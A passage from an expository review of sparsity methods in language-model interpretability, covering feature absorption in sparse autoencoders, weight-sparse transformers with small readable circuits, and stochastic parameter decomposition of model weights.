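Another problem comes from the preference for sparsity itself. *A is for Absorption* found that a general feature often fails to fire where it should because a more specific one has taken over its role. For example, a passage about algebra should activate both a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature. If the algebra direction also contains the mathematics part, one feature can do the work of both, and the mathematics feature stays silent on algebra. With two directions at right angles and both strengths equal to 1, merging them lowers the penalty as follows:

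| Penalty | Two features | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |

The closer a penalty comes to counting nonzero values, the more it rewards merging features. Replacing L1 with L0 therefore removes the shrinkage but may encourage more merging.

### Language models with very few weights

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how the weights compute it. Training a language model to have few nonzero weights can make that computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code this way. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The number of weights they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one in a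 thousand is left. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations.

Bertsimas and colleagues found good starting formulas in much the same way. Gao and colleagues compared the method with hard-concrete gates on a small language task, and the gates gave slightly higher loss at every sparsity level. Under strong penalties, the gates often zeroed all the weights, which stopped the model from learning, so the researchers had to set a minimum value for the penalty.

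To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

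One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
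3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. The description of the circuit was specific enough to predict a failure, and being able to make such predictions is also one of the best arguments for short formulas.

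A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because chips are built for dense matrices. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with layers that translate between the two, and report promising but preliminary results.

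### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition splits each of a language model's weight matrices into a sum of subcomponents, without changing the model. Each subcomponent reads from a single direction of the matrix's input and writes to a single direction of its output. Together, the subcomponents are meant to reproduce the model, with only a few needed for any one token.

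In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) train a second network to assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, would not change the output for this input. Each training step multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the loss penalizes any resulting change in the output. Setting every g to 1 would trivially avoid any change, so the loss also includes an Lp penalty, the sum of all the values of g^p.

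The tests on toy models used p = 1 or p = 2. An L2 penalty works here, although in a formula it removes no terms and tends to spread a coefficient over several of them. If a necessary subcomponent splits in two, both halves are still necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. In an autoencoder, splitting a feature of strength 1 into two identical features of strength 0.5 would instead halve an L2 penalty. The importance of an unnecessary subcomponent can also reach zero, because raising it does not reduce the fitting error.

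The penalty also causes little shrinkage, because it applies to the importances and not to the weights inside each subcomponent. If it lowers an importance from 1 to 0.95, training may scale that subcomponent down by up to 5 per cent. An earlier method kept a fixed number k of components per input, and its results were very sensitive to k.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained with both random removals and removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. They lowered the exponent p steadily from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 steps, because a small p comes closer to counting the nonzero importances but a large p is much easier to optimise. As p falls, the penalty on an importance of 1 stays the same, while the penalty on an importance of 0.1 rises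 from 0.01 to 0.40.

Weight-sparse models also start dense. When the number of active features allowed in an autoencoder changed during training, the autoencoder learned the right features if that number started too high, but not if it started too low. The successful runs all start with many parts in use and gradually reduce their number. This also helps when learning formulas, where raising the penalty strength α gradually from zero avoids many of the local minima.

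Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows how well the model still predicted text under different removals of subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
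| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for this to be much evidence about which method is better. They also compared their decomposition method with transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. With each method's standard training, decomposition predicted text better at the same number of active parts, but it had no advantage when they trained both methods on matching objectives.

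The description also holds up poorly against some combinations of removals. If removing an unimportant subcomponent really changed nothing, no combination should matter. But a 20-step search for the most harmful combination changed the model's predictions moderately, and a 160-step search left them little like the originals. The researchers argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness a faithful description needs.

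### Parts without names

Unlike the terms of a formula, which have a meaning before training starts, a feature or subcomponent is given a meaning only after training, when someone looks at the texts on which it is active and proposes a description. That description can be too narrow. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of their quotation-mark circuit on ordinary code, some but not all kept the meaning they had in the task.

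Sparsity also helps the reader less with language models than with material laws. A material law with two terms is the whole model, whereas 205 important subcomponents describe only one token, and the next token may need a different set. A person could work through such a description by hand, as Lipton's notion of a simulatable model requires, only for a single narrow behaviour. Trying every combination was the most reliable way to check the selection for short formulas, but there are far too many ways to choose 200 features out of 32,768.

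Whether more sparsity makes a model more interpretable can depend on how researchers measure interpretability. In the weight-sparse models, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node could be replaced by a switch with two values, which would make it easier to explain. At a fixed total size, this replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights.

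A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained without first choosing a task. It covers the weight-sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Comparing only nonzero weights is fairer because nearly all the weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation.
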